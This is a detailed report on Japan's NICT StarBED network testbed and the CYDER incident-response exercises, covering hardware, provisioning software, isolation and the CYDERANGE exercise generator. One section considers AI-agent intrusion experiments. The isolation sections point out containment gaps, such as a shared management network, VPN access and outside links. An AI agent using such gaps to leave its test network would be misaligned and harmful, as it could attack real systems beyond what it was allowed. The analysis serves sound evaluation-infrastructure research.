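# Japan's StarBED testbed and the CYDER cyber defence exercises

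## StarBED, CYDER and the institute that runs them

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) runs both StarBED and CYDER. StarBED is a large public testbed for computer networks in Nomi, a city in Ishikawa Prefecture on the Sea of Japan. A testbed is a shared facility where researchers build and run experiments, in this case on StarBED's servers and switches. CYDER, short for Cyber Defense Exercise with Recurrence, is a set of courses in which staff of Japanese government offices, local authorities and infrastructure companies practise responding to a cyberattack. The courses follow a scenario, which is a planned sequence of attacks and tasks. Trainees need an office network to work on, and StarBED's servers have supplied it.

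### NICT and its ministry

NICT is Japan's only public research institute specialising in information and communications technology, and most of its work is unrelated to StarBED or CYDER. Its newsletter on the institute's new organisation (NICT, 2026) gives far more space to weather radar, optical fibre, atomic clocks and machine translation than to security training. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications and local government, supervises NICT. In a profile of the institute, MIC lists cyber exercises among NICT's public services, alongside Japan Standard Time, space weather forecasts and the calibration of radio equipment.

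In each five-year cycle of supervision, MIC sets objectives and NICT writes a plan to meet them. MIC and the Finance Ministry issued the current objectives, *国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構 中長期目標（第６期）* (2026), in February 2026. The objectives list practical cyber exercises under cybersecurity, based on a specific clause of the NICT Act, the institute's founding law. Testbeds appear under other headings, mostly in connection with "Beyond 5G", the generation of mobile networks after 5G.

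The organisation chart has the same split. A NICT leaflet on the structure in force since April 2026 places the National Cyber Training Center, which runs CYDER, inside the Cybersecurity Research Institute (NICT, 2026). The institute's other units work on cryptography, attack observation, insecure household devices, cooperation with industry and, since 2025, the security of AI, according to *サイバーセキュリティ研究所ダイジェスト*, an overview by the institute's director (Inoue, 2026). StarBED belongs to the Testbed Research and Development Promotion Center, which is outside all five of NICT's research institutes. An outside group that wanted both the machines and the exercise software would therefore deal with two departments.

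StarBED has many users besides CYDER. NICT's *About the Testbed Research and Development Promotion Center* lists it as one of six facilities open to industry, universities and government. NICT's *History of StarBED Project* shows that StarBED has hosted an imitation online shop for the Hardening security competitions nearly every year since 2012. Other users have tested cloud software, storage for uncompressed 8K video and ways of detecting file-sharing traffic.

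In an early CYDER exercise, held in FY2015 (Japanese fiscal years run from April to March), StarBED supplied the servers and the rest of the course came from elsewhere. The servers, in Nomi, ran an imitation of the office network of an organisation with several thousand employees. The staff who played the attacker sat in Shinagawa, in Tokyo, and used real malware. MIC's *実践的サイバー防御演習*, a one-page diagram of the arrangement, also shows JGN-X, a high-speed NICT research network. The scenario drew on that year's attack on the Japan Pension Service.

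### Ten office machines, simulated and emulated

People in the field often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Simulation means calculating a network's behaviour from a model, without running the real software. Emulation means running real operating systems and software on a network built to behave like the one under study.

Someone might want to know what happens after a clerk opens an infected attachment in a small office with seven desktop PCs, a mail server, a file server and a web server.

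In a simulation, the office is a table in a program on a laptop. Each of the ten machines is a row with an address and a state, "clean" or "infected", and the modeller supplies the rules. One rule might be that an infected machine contacts one of the other nine at random every minute and infects it with a probability of 0.3. The program can replay the outbreak ten thousand times in seconds and calculate how long it usually takes to reach the file server. But the simulation contains no mail software, password store or log files. If the real office has a shared folder that anyone can open, a simulated attacker cannot find it unless the modeller thought to include it.

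In an emulation of ten machines, ten operating systems start up. The mail server runs real mail software, and the malware executes and leaves traces on real disks and logs that a trainee can search. Emulation takes time and hardware. Reboots can't be sped up, and somebody has to install and configure all ten machines.

Each of the ten is a node, a physical or virtual computer in an experiment. A physical node occupies its own server. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, and many can share one server, so the entire office might fit on a single machine in Nomi. A network of virtual machines still counts as emulation because only the hardware is imitated, while the operating system and programs are real.

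The nodes also need a network. On a testbed, many experiments share the same physical switches, and moving cables for each one would be impractical, so operators use VLANs, which are separate networks created by switch settings. They might put the seven PCs on one VLAN and the three servers on another, with a router between them as in the real office. A second copy of the office gets its own pair of VLANs. Because the copies are isolated from each other, they can use the same addresses and machine names, and operators don't have to change the configuration for each copy.

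A cyber range is an isolated network built for practising or testing attack and defence. The Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), a graduate university also in Nomi, uses the term a little more narrowly. Its *Cyber Range Organization and Design* (2016) defines a cyber range as a virtual environment for practical security training. StarBED is a place where people can build a cyber range, but it is not one itself under either definition.

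The WIDE Project's *StarBEDを中核とした北陸地区での研究開発の取り組み* attributes the building of StarBED to the limits of software simulators. In 2002, researchers who wanted to test internet technology at scale mostly used simulators, because assembling enough real machines cost too much. But most simulators required a special version of the program under test, so researchers could not test the version that would later run on the internet. WIDE, a Japanese consortium of internet researchers, still recommended simulators for trying out a new idea under ideal conditions.

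The "star" in StarBED is the asterisk that programmers use for "anything", because the testbed is meant for any purpose. Descriptions of the testbed have varied. NICT calls the 2002 facility an "internet simulator" in its project history. In *StarBED*, a set of slides from the project's early years, Shinoda preferred "Internet Emulator" and stressed that it was hardware-based, though the same slide also uses "Emulator / Simulator". NICT now calls it a "large-scale emulation platform", which fits what the machines have done from the start. Since 2021, StarBED has combined emulation with simulation in an environment named CyReal, which lets users calculate physical phenomena from a model and connect the results to emulated and real systems.

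The difference matters a great deal for attacks, because break-ins often depend on details that nobody would put into a model, such as a forgotten account or an old version of a web application. Only an emulated network has such details for an attacker to find.

### A civilian kind of defence

CYDER trainees practise incident response: detecting, containing, investigating, reporting and recovering from an attack on their own organisation's network. The exercise is not military, although "cyber defence exercise" sounds military in English. Its Japanese name uses *bōgyo*, protection against an attack, while the Ministry of Defense's name uses *bōei*, the defence of a country.

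NICT's *ナショナルサイバートレーニングセンターにおけるセキュリティ人材育成の取組について* (2022), a reference document on its training programmes, lists the Defence Ministry as one of 30 eligible national bodies, along with the Supreme Court, the Bank of Japan and the Imperial Household Agency. The list also includes 87 incorporated agencies, among them the mint and the space agency, as well as prefectures, towns and villages, and companies in 14 infrastructure sectors such as water, railways and hospitals.

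NICT has also taught attack techniques in a separate programme, Cyber Colosseo, which trained staff for the Tokyo 2020 Olympic and Paralympic Games. In its harder courses, teams broke into each other's emulated networks. The programme ended in FY2021, and CYDER's most advanced course draws on its material.

### How the two came together

- **April 2002.** The Telecommunications Advancement Organization, a public body that merged into NICT two years later, opened StarBED with 512 PC servers. None of them is still in use.
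- **FY2013.** MIC started CYDER as a trial, with NICT providing the exercise environment. MIC's *CYDER（実践的サイバー防御演習）の概要*, a summary from FY2015, has it as a five-year programme for people who administer networks in government offices and large companies.
- **FY2016.** NICT took CYDER over. The cabinet's 2015 cybersecurity strategy had already called for the use of NICT's exercise facilities and its knowledge of attacks, and an amendment to the NICT Act, in force from May 2016, made the institute responsible. The stated aim was stable, continuous operation with a much stronger organisation behind it.
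- **April 2017.** NICT founded the National Cyber Training Center, which grew out of a smaller research centre for training security staff.
- **FY2018.** CYDERANGE entered regular use. NICT had developed this software by the end of FY2017 to generate scenarios and build exercise networks automatically. Before that, staff generally put together the scenario and the network by hand for each new exercise programme.
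- **April 2026.** NICT's current plan began; it runs to March 2031. The outline in NICT's announcement of its 6th Mid- to Long-Term Plan (2026) has cybersecurity among four strategic fields and testbed construction among the supporting research themes.

CYDER may well still run on StarBED, but NICT's recent descriptions don't confirm it. The clearest statement dates from August 2022, when NICT described CYDERANGE as running on StarBED in an environment cut off from the internet. In its 2026 newsletter, NICT describes CYDER without mentioning where the exercise networks run, and its current StarBED page lists training only as one possible use. It is therefore safer to say that CYDER ran on StarBED from 2013 to 2022 than to say that it does so now.

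### AI intrusion experiments

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. In an AI intrusion experiment, the agent tries to break into and move through an emulated network. In the ten-machine office, the experimenters might give the agent control of one desktop PC and tell it to copy a payroll file from the file server. The agent issues a command, receives the output and issues another, perhaps hundreds of times, until it has the file or runs out of time or budget. Software records every step.

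One such run gives little evidence of how often an agent succeeds. The same model can take a different route on each attempt, and an agent that succeeds once might succeed on nearly every try or on one in twenty. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate and n the number of runs. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for ten runs, which is too large to distinguish two models of similar ability, and 5 points for a hundred runs.

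Those runs cannot share a network, because an intruder changes passwords, deletes logs and leaves programs behind, which would make it easier or harder for the next agent to break in. Every run needs the office in exactly its original state. Experimenters can reset a single copy between runs, but a hundred ten-hour runs would then take about six weeks. Running a hundred copies side by side would take ten hours but require 1,000 nodes.

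The copies must also be isolated, because an agent that strays into a neighbouring network spoils the results from both, and one that reaches the internet may attack real computers.

CYDER has had to meet much the same requirement for people. In NICT's 2020 newsletter issue *No more waiting. Security Human Resource Development*, staff describe classes of about 30 who split into groups of three or four. Each group gets its own independent copy of the network, where trainees can run commands they would never dare to try at work. Each class therefore uses roughly eight to ten copies, built from one scenario. Nothing else at NICT is as close to the set-up an AI intrusion experiment needs, which is why a training programme for municipal IT staff is relevant here.

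CYDER trainees, however, investigate an attack that the organisers have staged, so their network has to contain convincing traces of a break-in. An AI agent has to carry out the break-in itself, so a network that is excellent for CYDER can be useless for the agent if it lacks weaknesses that really work, all the way from the first PC to the payroll file.

Several kinds of evidence, of unequal weight, help show how far StarBED, together with the software and experience that NICT has built up around CYDER, could host experiments of this kind in large numbers. Design papers and equipment records give the number of machines and the means of separating experiments, but they do not prove performance. Measured tests of the software are stronger evidence because they show how long it took to build a network of a given size. Records of human attackers and malware on emulated networks help show whether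 such networks are realistic enough to be worth attacking. CYDER's training records show how often NICT has delivered working copies on schedule, but for people, who behave differently from software agents. Laws, objectives and budgets determine what the facilities are for and who may use them. All this evidence is measured against experiments with AI agents, which show how large the networks were, how many runs the testers needed and what went wrong.

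## How StarBED works, from its design papers and equipment records

All of StarBED's servers are at one site in Nomi, and each is connected to two separate networks. Experiments run on one network, and operators and users manage the servers through the other, which they use to switch servers on, install software and fetch results. This layout dates from 2002 and is still used, although the original servers are all gone. NICT's *StarBED Equipment* divides the facility into servers, management switches and experiment switches.

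### Two networks for each server

A 2007 paper from the WIDE Project treats a separate management network as a basic requirement, because control commands and experiment traffic would disturb each other if they shared the same wires. *Realistic Simulation of Internet*, by Miyachi, Nakata and colleagues, adds that fixed management addresses let users give the experiment network any addresses they like, including those of a real office. Without the fixed addresses, somebody would have to set up each server by hand from its own console, which is impractical with hundreds of servers.

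The second network also lets operators reach the servers when an experiment breaks its own network. If the management link fails as well, they can operate any server's keyboard and screen from a single console in the building.

Users configure the layout of the experiment network with VLANs. In October 2010 this network had eight large switches with about 2,100 ports in total. StarBED did not supply routers to connect the VLANs, so users set up one of their servers as a router or brought a hardware router to Nomi.

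Several groups can use StarBED at once, each with its own servers. Nakata, Uda and colleagues call this space division in *StarBED2*. It is simpler than the sharing in a commercial cloud, where unrelated customers often have virtual machines on the same hardware.

StarBED's designers deliberately kept everything at one site. Netbed, an American testbed of the same period, joined clusters of PCs in different places. According to the WIDE Project paper, a researcher who sees something odd on such a testbed can't easily tell whether the experiment or the connection between sites caused it. The paper also argues against connecting unfinished software to the internet. With only one site, StarBED lacked the natural delays of a long-distance network, so users who wanted delays had to add them with software.

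### One experiment, from booking to clean-up

For most of StarBED's life, users ran their experiments with SpringOS, which despite its name is a set of programs on the management servers, not an operating system. *StarBED and SpringOS Architectures and Their Performance* (Miyachi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of it and includes timings of the main programs from October 2010. The ten-machine office, with seven desktop PCs and three servers, serves here as the example experiment. In this example, each office machine has its own physical server, and an eleventh server acts as the router.

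The researcher first booked the servers by email. An older set of rules, NICT's *Regarding the Use of Hokuriku StarBED Technology Center Facilities*, divides the year into two-month periods, each with a deadline about two weeks before it starts. On the form, the user entered how many servers they wanted from each hardware group and how many VLAN numbers. The choice of group mattered because a router between two VLANs needs two ports on the experiment network, and most of the 2002 machines had only one, whereas the 2009 machines had two. The rules also warn that "Nodes can crash" and advise users to request extras, so the researcher might have booked thirteen servers instead of eleven.

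A SpringOS program called the Experimental Resource Manager kept the list of servers and VLAN numbers. It matched the machines in the researcher's plan to free servers within the booking and locked those servers against other requests. The other programs checked with it before they acted, so a user who mistyped a server's name could not switch off a server that belonged to another project.

The researcher then switched the servers on remotely. The power manager could send a Wake-on-LAN message, which signals a sleeping machine's network card to start it up, or use the small controllers built into many servers. These still respond when the operating system has frozen.

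Next, the researcher set up one of the seven desktop PCs by hand as a template and ran a program named pickup. The template PC restarted with a tiny operating system loaded over the network, which read the disk, compressed its contents and uploaded them to a file server. A second program, wipeout, wrote this disk image to the other six PCs. The mail, file and web servers and the router would each have needed their own image.

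Miyachi and colleagues timed the copying of a Linux installation on a 20-gigabyte partition. Creating the image took 42 to 59 minutes after they had filled the unused disk space with zeros, which compress to almost nothing. Writing it to 128 servers took 25 to 30 minutes, or 12 to 14 seconds per server. In 2006 the same job had taken more than six hours for 200 of the oldest servers, even with a much smaller partition. By 2010 it took 40 minutes. Above 16 servers, the time rose linearly with the number of servers, which the researchers attributed to a single file server having to send every copy separately.

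On the oldest machines, an image was 9.1 gigabytes without the zero-filling step and 0.76 gigabytes with it. The researchers attributed the difference to "garbage" that earlier experiments had left on the disks. Pickup copied a raw partition, including its free space, so the image contained this leftover data, and wipeout would then have written it to every server that received the image. This hardly matters for a test of network speed, but it might if the earlier experiment involved malware or passwords.

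Seven identical PCs still need different names and addresses. Each could derive its settings from its fixed management address, or the researcher could send the configuration commands later as part of the scenario.

The researcher wrote a short text file to build the office network. A line such as "joinvlan 235 f001-168:0" put one port on each of 168 servers into VLAN 235. The office needed only two VLANs, and the router had one port in each. The switch manager looked up which physical switch port belonged to which server, checked ownership and changed the settings. It also set up the links between switches when a VLAN spanned more than one switch.

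Large layouts were slow to configure. One VLAN with 128 ports took about two and a half minutes, but 128 VLANs with one port each took six and a half. At 384 ports, a VLAN no longer fit on its first switch, and the extra configuration added four minutes. Miyachi and colleagues warned that several thousand ports might take a long time. Users also had to book VLAN numbers in advance, because the usual standard allows only 4,094 on one set of switches.

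A program called kuroyuri then ran the scenario. A client on each server carried out a list of ordinary commands, and a central copy of kuroyuri synchronised the servers. In the timing test, every server reported that it was ready, waited for a signal, sent five test messages to the same address and reported back. The test took half a second longer with 150 servers than with one. In the office, the researcher could have had the mail server deliver an infected attachment, then waited until one PC reported that it was open before starting the next step on the file server. A half-second delay would not matter there, but it might in a study of how routers react within milliseconds.

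At the end, the same mechanism uploaded each server's logs to a management server. Researchers could also record the network traffic, because all the switches carrying it were in one place.

Under the older rules, users were responsible for returning software, cabling and switch settings to their initial state. Wipeout could rewrite either one partition or the whole disk, but only a whole-disk rewrite would remove something hidden on another partition. Neither option changes the firmware of the motherboard or the network cards. To repeat an experiment, a researcher could leave the VLANs as they were and write the saved images again.

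Users did not have to use SpringOS for any of this. Once NICT had assigned the servers, users could install their own management tools or use only wipeout from SpringOS. For a standard experiment, kuroyuri could use a single configuration file to carry out every step, from choosing the servers to running the last command.

### From SpringOS to TENTOU

NICT has since retired SpringOS. NICT's *StarBED Features & Advantages* page marks SpringOS and several companion tools "End of service" and lists TENTOU as the current support software.

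NICT has described TENTOU much less fully than SpringOS. According to a NICT summary of the present service, support software installs disk images, configures switches and runs commands on each server, which is most of what SpringOS did. *CyReal 20 Years of Experience and Beyond in StarBED Technology* (Shinoda, 2023) describes the successor to SpringOS as a group of loosely connected, Unix-style tools around a central service that manages resources. Neither account names TENTOU, but both are almost certainly about it. A user today probably goes through the same stages as the researcher in 2010, with different commands.

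The old timings no longer apply, because file servers and disks are faster now and an up-to-date Windows image is many times larger than the Linux image of 2010. But each server still has a single one-gigabit management port, as the 2009 machines did, according to NICT's FY2023 data sheet, *CyReal実証環境 基礎データ*. If disk images still travel over the management network, sending 20 gigabytes to a server takes almost three minutes even with no other delays.

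### From 512 servers to 256

StarBED grew for more than a decade and then shrank. It opened with 512 PCs and had 680 by 2006. In October 2010 it had 1,070, including 150 that belonged to JAIST, the neighbouring university, which let other researchers use them when it did not need them. In FY2015 the WIDE Project counted 1,396, the highest figure on record. *IoTテストベッドとしてのStarBED* (Miyachi, 2018), a talk by the head of the centre in Nomi, listed 1,160 servers in six groups.

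NICT then withdrew the older groups one by one. The July 2021 version of *StarBED Equipment* lists only group P as in service, and that group had 240 servers in 2018. But Miyachi (2022), in *高信頼・高可塑B5G/IoTテストベッド 新提供機能紹介*, put the number of servers at about 400 for FY2022. These figures are consistent only if group P had grown or the talk counted machines that the web page left out.

The current equipment dates from April 2023, when groups W and X replaced group P. The new groups have 256 identical Dell PowerEdge R650 servers, each with two 28-core processors, 512 gigabytes of memory, two 480-gigabyte solid-state disks and four 25-gigabit ports for experiments.

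| Date | Servers | Memory per server | Memory in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 512 | 0.5 GB | 0.26 TB |
| 2006 | 680 | 0.5 to 2 GB | 0.6 TB |
| October 2010 | 1,070 | 0.5 to 8 GB | 4.5 TB |
| February 2018 | 1,160 | 8 to 384 GB | 145 TB |
| Since April 2023 | 256 | 512 GB | 131 TB |

Each total is the number of servers in a group multiplied by the memory of one server. A single server now has twice the combined memory of all 512 machines in 2002.

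Fewer servers can now hold more virtual nodes because each server has more memory, and every virtual machine needs a share of it. A virtual desktop PC with four gigabytes would have taken half the memory of a 2009 server, and the host needs some for itself, so each server could hold about one. A current server has room for more than a hundred. StarBED's 1,070 machines in 2010 had, in total, less than a twenty-ninth of the memory the testbed has today.

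However, StarBED has about a tenth less memory than it had in 2018, and its processor cores have fallen from roughly 17,700 to 14,336, although the new cores are faster. NICT now gets a similar capacity from less than a quarter as many machines.

Researchers who need physical machines, for example to measure performance, can now use at most 256. A server crash is also more disruptive because it takes down every virtual machine on that server.

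Local storage has shrunk too. The two disks in each server hold identical data to protect against a disk failure, which leaves only 480 gigabytes of usable space. The group P servers had 2.8 terabytes. Twelve desktop PCs at 40 gigabytes each would fill a current server's disks long before they used up its memory. Virtual machines can avoid this if they are set up to share one base image and store only their own changes.

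NICT says the experiment backbone can carry up to 200 gigabits per second. Two servers sending at full speed on all their ports could fill it. The figure may be out of date, because NICT's page already gave it in 2021, when the servers had much slower ports.

### Where the million comes from

NICT has long advertised StarBED as a testbed for a million nodes. In its project history, NICT writes that the servers added in 2009 allowed experiments at the "hundreds to a million node level". Nagano's slides from early 2026, *NICT総合テストベッドの今後の方向性*, give the same million-node figure for the testbed of 2016 to 2020 and for 2021 onwards. Leaflets from NICT (2018) and NICT (2019) give a lower maximum of several hundred thousand nodes with virtualisation, when StarBED had about a thousand servers.

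The most concrete basis for the claim is a trial from about 2005, which Shinoda recalled in his 2023 slides. Researchers ran a million sensors on the 512 original machines, each as a single process, or one small program among many on the same operating system. That is almost 2,000 sensors per machine, with about 260 kilobytes of memory for each sensor. This is enough memory for a program that occasionally reports a temperature, but too little to start an ordinary operating system. Shinoda called the trial a simulation and used it as an example of trading fidelity for scale.

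So the million was a real achievement, but a different one from emulating a million office PCs. Nakata and colleagues designed the early StarBED to run a few dozen full virtual machines per PC, and spoke of several thousand nodes in all. They warned that virtual machines sometimes make results unacceptably unrealistic. Their goal for the next version was hundreds of thousands of nodes, which depended on emulating simpler devices.

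Running a million virtual machines on the present hardware would put 3,900 on each server, where each would have about 130 megabytes of memory and 70 would share each core. A stripped-down version of Linux might run with that little. If the virtual machines were desktop PCs with four gigabytes each, the 256 servers would have enough memory for about 32,000, and the limit would be closer to 3,000 without shared disk images. NICT has also ended its service for XENebula, the tool it built to run very many virtual machines on one server.

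The largest experiments on record used far fewer than a million nodes. The WIDE Project paper describes a study of group communication with more than 1,000 nodes, in which virtual machines simulated the users and physical servers formed the core of the network. Miyachi reported a 7,000-unit test for a network product named IntraPOLICE II. StarBED never had 7,000 servers, so most of those units must have been virtual.

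### Crashes, repeat runs and actual use

Design papers are good evidence of what a testbed can do under favourable conditions. The 2010 timings show that SpringOS could write an image to 128 servers in under half an hour. But Miyachi and colleagues did not report how often a server failed to start or ended up with a faulty disk, and they said their measurements were not enough to identify the bottlenecks.

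NICT's rules for users suggest that failures were routine. Besides advising users to book spare servers, NICT states in a 2022 user guide that it does not guarantee the quality or performance of its testbeds and may stop them for repairs. Staff help users on weekdays from 10:00 to 17:00, so an experiment that breaks on a Friday evening may well stay broken until Monday unless the users can repair it over the remote connection.

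Repeatability also has limits. Running the same commands at the same moments removes human error, but real operating systems never start in exactly the same condition twice. The WIDE Project paper points out that tiny differences between nodes can add up to a large difference across the network. It argues that researchers should accept some of this variation because real networks behave the same way. Researchers therefore need to run an experiment many times, even when every disk starts from the same image.

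Records of finished experiments are better evidence of reliability, although speakers are most likely to present the successful ones. The record of the IntraPOLICE II test is the most detailed. Sensors stopped responding on StarBED, a fault the developers had not found in earlier checks of the product's functions, performance and continuous running. They corrected the software, kept testing on StarBED for another two months and then released the product. One person prepared the test environment in two or three days. The developers estimated that preparing it with real equipment would have taken two people three weeks and cost an extra 200 to 260 million yen.

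In another case, a team used 100 physical servers to test cloud software and raised the data rate between virtual servers to 16 gigabits per second, six times the previous speed. Both experiments used servers that NICT has since removed. The public record for the current servers is mostly a list of events. NICT lists StarBED as the host of practice sessions for enPiT-Pro Security, a security training project, about twice a year, most recently in November 2025. The facility is evidently working and in use, but the list doesn't show how many of its 256 servers are busy on an ordinary day.

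### How StarBED keeps experiments apart

NICT presents isolation from the internet as one of StarBED's main attractions. In its FY2023 data sheet, it says that users may test malware and that the testbed can tolerate "failure". The WIDE Project wrote in 2015 that StarBED could accept security experiments that ordinary clouds could not, because it lends out whole physical machines and can change the wiring.

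VLANs separate one experiment from another. A switch forwards traffic only within a VLAN, and the VLAN is set on the switch, so an intruder who takes complete control of a server still cannot move it to another network. To change the VLAN, the intruder would have to break into the switch or get a false request past the switch manager, which first checks who has booked the server.

Virtual machines weaken this arrangement somewhat. When two copies of an office run on one physical server, only software on that server keeps them apart, and an attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine gets past it. NICT assigns whole servers to a user, so the damage would usually stay within one project, but it could still spread between copies that must not affect each other.

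Separation from the outside world is a default that the operators can change. NICT's *Facility Sharing Scheme for Beyond 5G R&D* (2023) describes StarBED as "physically independent from other networks" and, in the next line, as accessible over the internet and connectable to outside research networks. The older design resolves the apparent contradiction. A firewall stood between the experiment network, the management network, the network for visitors' laptops and the internet, and Miyachi and colleagues wrote that it "usually" isolated the experiments. The word is accurate, since there were several ways through:

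- Users could work from elsewhere over a VPN, an encrypted connection into the facility, at any time of day.
- Two outside lines, to the WIDE network and to NICT's own research network JGN, could carry traffic into and out of an experiment. In 2007 each ran at ten gigabits per second, and users could reach the internet through them.
- Users could plug in their own equipment, which might have a wireless or mobile connection.

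Users who wanted an outside line had to tell NICT in advance, and the operators set up the network equipment and reserved a fixed VLAN number for the link. Some experiments depended on such a link. In the study with more than 1,000 nodes, the researchers sent traffic over JGN to a university in Nara and back so that it picked up the delays of a real long-distance network.

NICT's equipment page still lists both links, but that list is probably out of date. According to Nagano, JGN has ended as a testbed and continues only as a community of researchers.

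The design papers give the management network too little attention. Servers in different experiments all connect to it, so malware that controls one server could try to attack the file server that holds the disk images, or another project's machines, through the management network without crossing a VLAN on the experiment side. Miyachi and colleagues mention a firewall between the two networks but no barriers between servers within the management network. NICT may have added some since. Anyone planning to run hostile software on StarBED would want to know whether it has, and would probably ask the operators to block the management ports during the experiment.

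### CyReal: mixing calculated, emulated and real parts

Each five-year phase of StarBED has had its own theme. The theme for 2021 to 2025 was CyReal, a name that joins "cyber" and "real". Each piece of a CyReal experiment can be a simulator, an emulated machine or an actual device.

Miyachi described an example in 2018, an experiment that NICT had run before CyReal. A simulator calculated how pedestrians moved, when each began to use the network, and for how long. Whenever a simulated pedestrian went online, a physical server in StarBED sent the corresponding data over the experiment network, so the traffic and congestion were real. If congestion made the connection fail, StarBED reported this to the simulator, and the simulated pedestrian reacted.

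StarBED has only cables between its servers, so the same researchers built a tool to emulate radio links. *Research and Development of Testbed that Enables Evaluation of IoT Technologies* (Akashi, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes this tool, NETorium, which calculates how a wireless connection would behave and makes the wired one behave the same way. Smithsonian, another of their tools, connects simulated people, terrain and weather to emulated machines.

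CyReal puts these methods on a common control platform. In Nagano's diagram, the user writes a description of the experiment, and the platform installs the operating systems and software. While the experiment runs, small programs called agents pass commands and simulation values to its parts and keep their clocks synchronised. The parts send ordinary traffic directly to each other. NICT specifies the interface, which uses a common remote-login protocol, and users can define their own interface for unusual equipment.

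Timing is the difficult part of combining a simulator with emulated machines or real devices, because the simulator has to keep pace with them. If it falls behind, they receive old values. A mixed experiment can therefore include only as much simulated detail as the available processors can calculate in real time.

Users can change the mixture as their work progresses. They might start by simulating everything to see whether an idea makes sense, then replace the part they care about with real software, and finally connect an actual device. Mixing also allows larger experiments, because crudely simulating a thousand houses takes less computing power than emulating them. The same trade-off made the million sensors possible, but the experimenter can now choose the level of detail for each part.

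CyReal seems to have taken most of its planned phase to build. In the December 2023 guide, NICT still called it "currently under construction" on one page but described it as running on StarBED on another.

CyReal adds little for break-ins into an ordinary office network, because every machine an attacker might touch has to run real software anyway. It would be more useful for a water company. A simulator could calculate the level in a tank while the control computers and office network ran as emulated machines. An attacker who reached the control software and opened a valve would then see the level fall.

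## Software that builds exercise networks, and the tests of it

SpringOS could write one disk image to more than a hundred servers, but a hundred identical PCs do not resemble a real office. Office staff have accounts, passwords, half-finished documents and years of mail, and their machines keep logs of what they do. An incident-response exercise also needs traces of an attack, and these must be consistent. For example, if the mail server in the ten-machine office logged an infected attachment at 10:40, the logs on the clerk's PC cannot show it being opened at 10:35.

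Staff can create all of this by hand, machine by machine, and for years most did. Beuran, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Integrated Framework for Hands-on Cybersecurity Training*, call the manual approach "tedious, ineffective, and error-prone". Their group at JAIST surveyed Japanese training programmes and found that only one, the Hardening competition, consistently automated building its networks, and even there experts wrote the security content by hand.

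People who study malware need the same detail for another reason. Yasuda, Miura and colleagues (2017) explain in *Alfons* that some targeted malware relies on the target organisation's internal data, such as a password or the address of the server its PCs use to reach the internet. Other malware searches for documents and mail. Neither kind behaves on an empty machine as it would in a real attack, so the analyst learns little.

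### Alfons and its building blocks

NICT researchers in Nomi developed Alfons to build networks for both exercises and malware analysis. Alfons combines two kinds of block into a finished machine, called an "instance", which can be virtual or physical. The first, a component, is a ready-made disk image with an operating system and programs, which operators prepare once and then share. The second is a set of files that make one machine different from the next, such as settings, documents and mail. For example, a user can make a particular office's file-transfer server by adding one settings file to a component that contains Linux and the file-transfer program ProFTPD.

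Alfons adds the files while the machine is still switched off. It opens the disk image on its own server, writes the files into it with the right owners and permissions, and then sends the image to the server where the machine will run. SpringOS and Vagrant, a widely used open-source tool for setting up virtual machines, used a small agent program or a special account to configure machines that were already running, and left it there afterwards. This is harmless in a test of network software, but in an exercise a trainee might waste an hour investigating the operators' own account, and malware that looks for signs of an analysis lab might detect the agent or account and stay inactive.

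Settings files often differ by only a word or a number, so a component can hold templates with gaps. Alfons fills the simplest gaps, such as the machine's name, with what the user typed. For others, it runs a small script and inserts the result. Each of four teams can therefore have a mail server with a different address without anyone editing four sets of files.

The user describes the network in a short text file, with invented names for the servers and VLANs, and then tells Alfons which real servers and VLAN numbers to use. Alfons can save the completed network as a second file and later rebuild everything from it unattended. This suited StarBED, where users did not always get the same servers. They could copy a network to other machines by changing only the server and VLAN numbers.

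Yasuda and colleagues timed how long Alfons took to build a network for a hacking contest with four teams. Each team had its own physical server, which ran virtual machines for a firewall, a Windows 7 desktop, a file server, a database, and a combined name and mail server. A fifth physical server ran the router that joined the teams, bringing the total to 21 virtual machines. Over ten builds, the median time was 6,754 seconds, or about 113 minutes, and the slowest build took less than nine minutes longer than the fastest.

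Much of that time was spent waiting, because this version of Alfons set up the teams' servers one at a time. One team's network took about 27 minutes, including almost ten to install the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server. If Alfons had worked on all five servers at once, the contest network might have been ready in half an hour. The researchers named setting up the servers in parallel as a likely improvement.

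They also found that all the machines could communicate, the services ran as expected, and no machine except the router had a management connection. But they called this one case "still insufficient" and wanted experience from real use. NICT researchers have given only a rough figure for larger networks. Jingu, Takano and colleagues write that STARDUST, a system that lures attackers into an imitation company, can build an enterprise-scale network "within several hours".

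### CYDERANGE and its claims

Alfons builds the network a user describes, but a person still has to devise the exercise. NICT designed CYDERANGE to devise the exercise and build its network. NICT's *サイバー演習自動化システム“CYDERANGE”の開発と実運用の開始* (2018), a press release from the month before the system entered regular use, describes a scenario generator that produces the background story, the questions, the answers and a technical specification of the network. A second program reads the specification and builds the network, including the server that presents the questions to trainees.

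The generator is supposed to fit the scenario to a trainee's skill level and line of work. Previously, trainees chose the ready-made course they thought suited them. In its FY2017 annual report, NICT argued that the organisers should choose instead, on objective grounds, but conceded that judging a trainee's skill was very difficult. CYDERANGE therefore keeps a record of each trainee from registration onwards, over several years if they return.

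The software also records what trainees do during the exercise. An agent program on the exercise machines logs keystrokes, mouse actions and the windows a trainee opens, and sends them to a database called a Learning Record Store. The records follow the Experience API, an international standard for learning data that flight simulators also use. Each event is recorded as a short statement of who did what to which object, such as a trainee opening the proxy log. Many systems use this format, so other software can read the records.

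NICT planned to analyse these records with machine learning and measure how much trainees had learned. In a 2018 press release, it promised the analysis for FY2019 or later, but a year afterwards it postponed this to FY2020 or later. By then it had started research on logs from more than 3,000 trainees. In August 2022, NICT still said the data made precise measurement possible, but gave no results. Without the analysis, a trainee's profile probably contained little more than their registration details and the courses they had attended.

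NICT has made two large claims for CYDERANGE without publishing measurements for either. One, made in the press release and the two annual reports, is that automation can substantially cut the cost of running exercises. None of these documents gives working hours, costs or build times from before or after the change. The laboratory responsible grew from six people to thirteen between the two reports, but it also worked on other programmes, so the increase is weak evidence about CYDERANGE. A saving is plausible because CYDER holds about a hundred group exercises a year and building their networks by hand would be expensive, but nobody outside NICT can tell how large it was.

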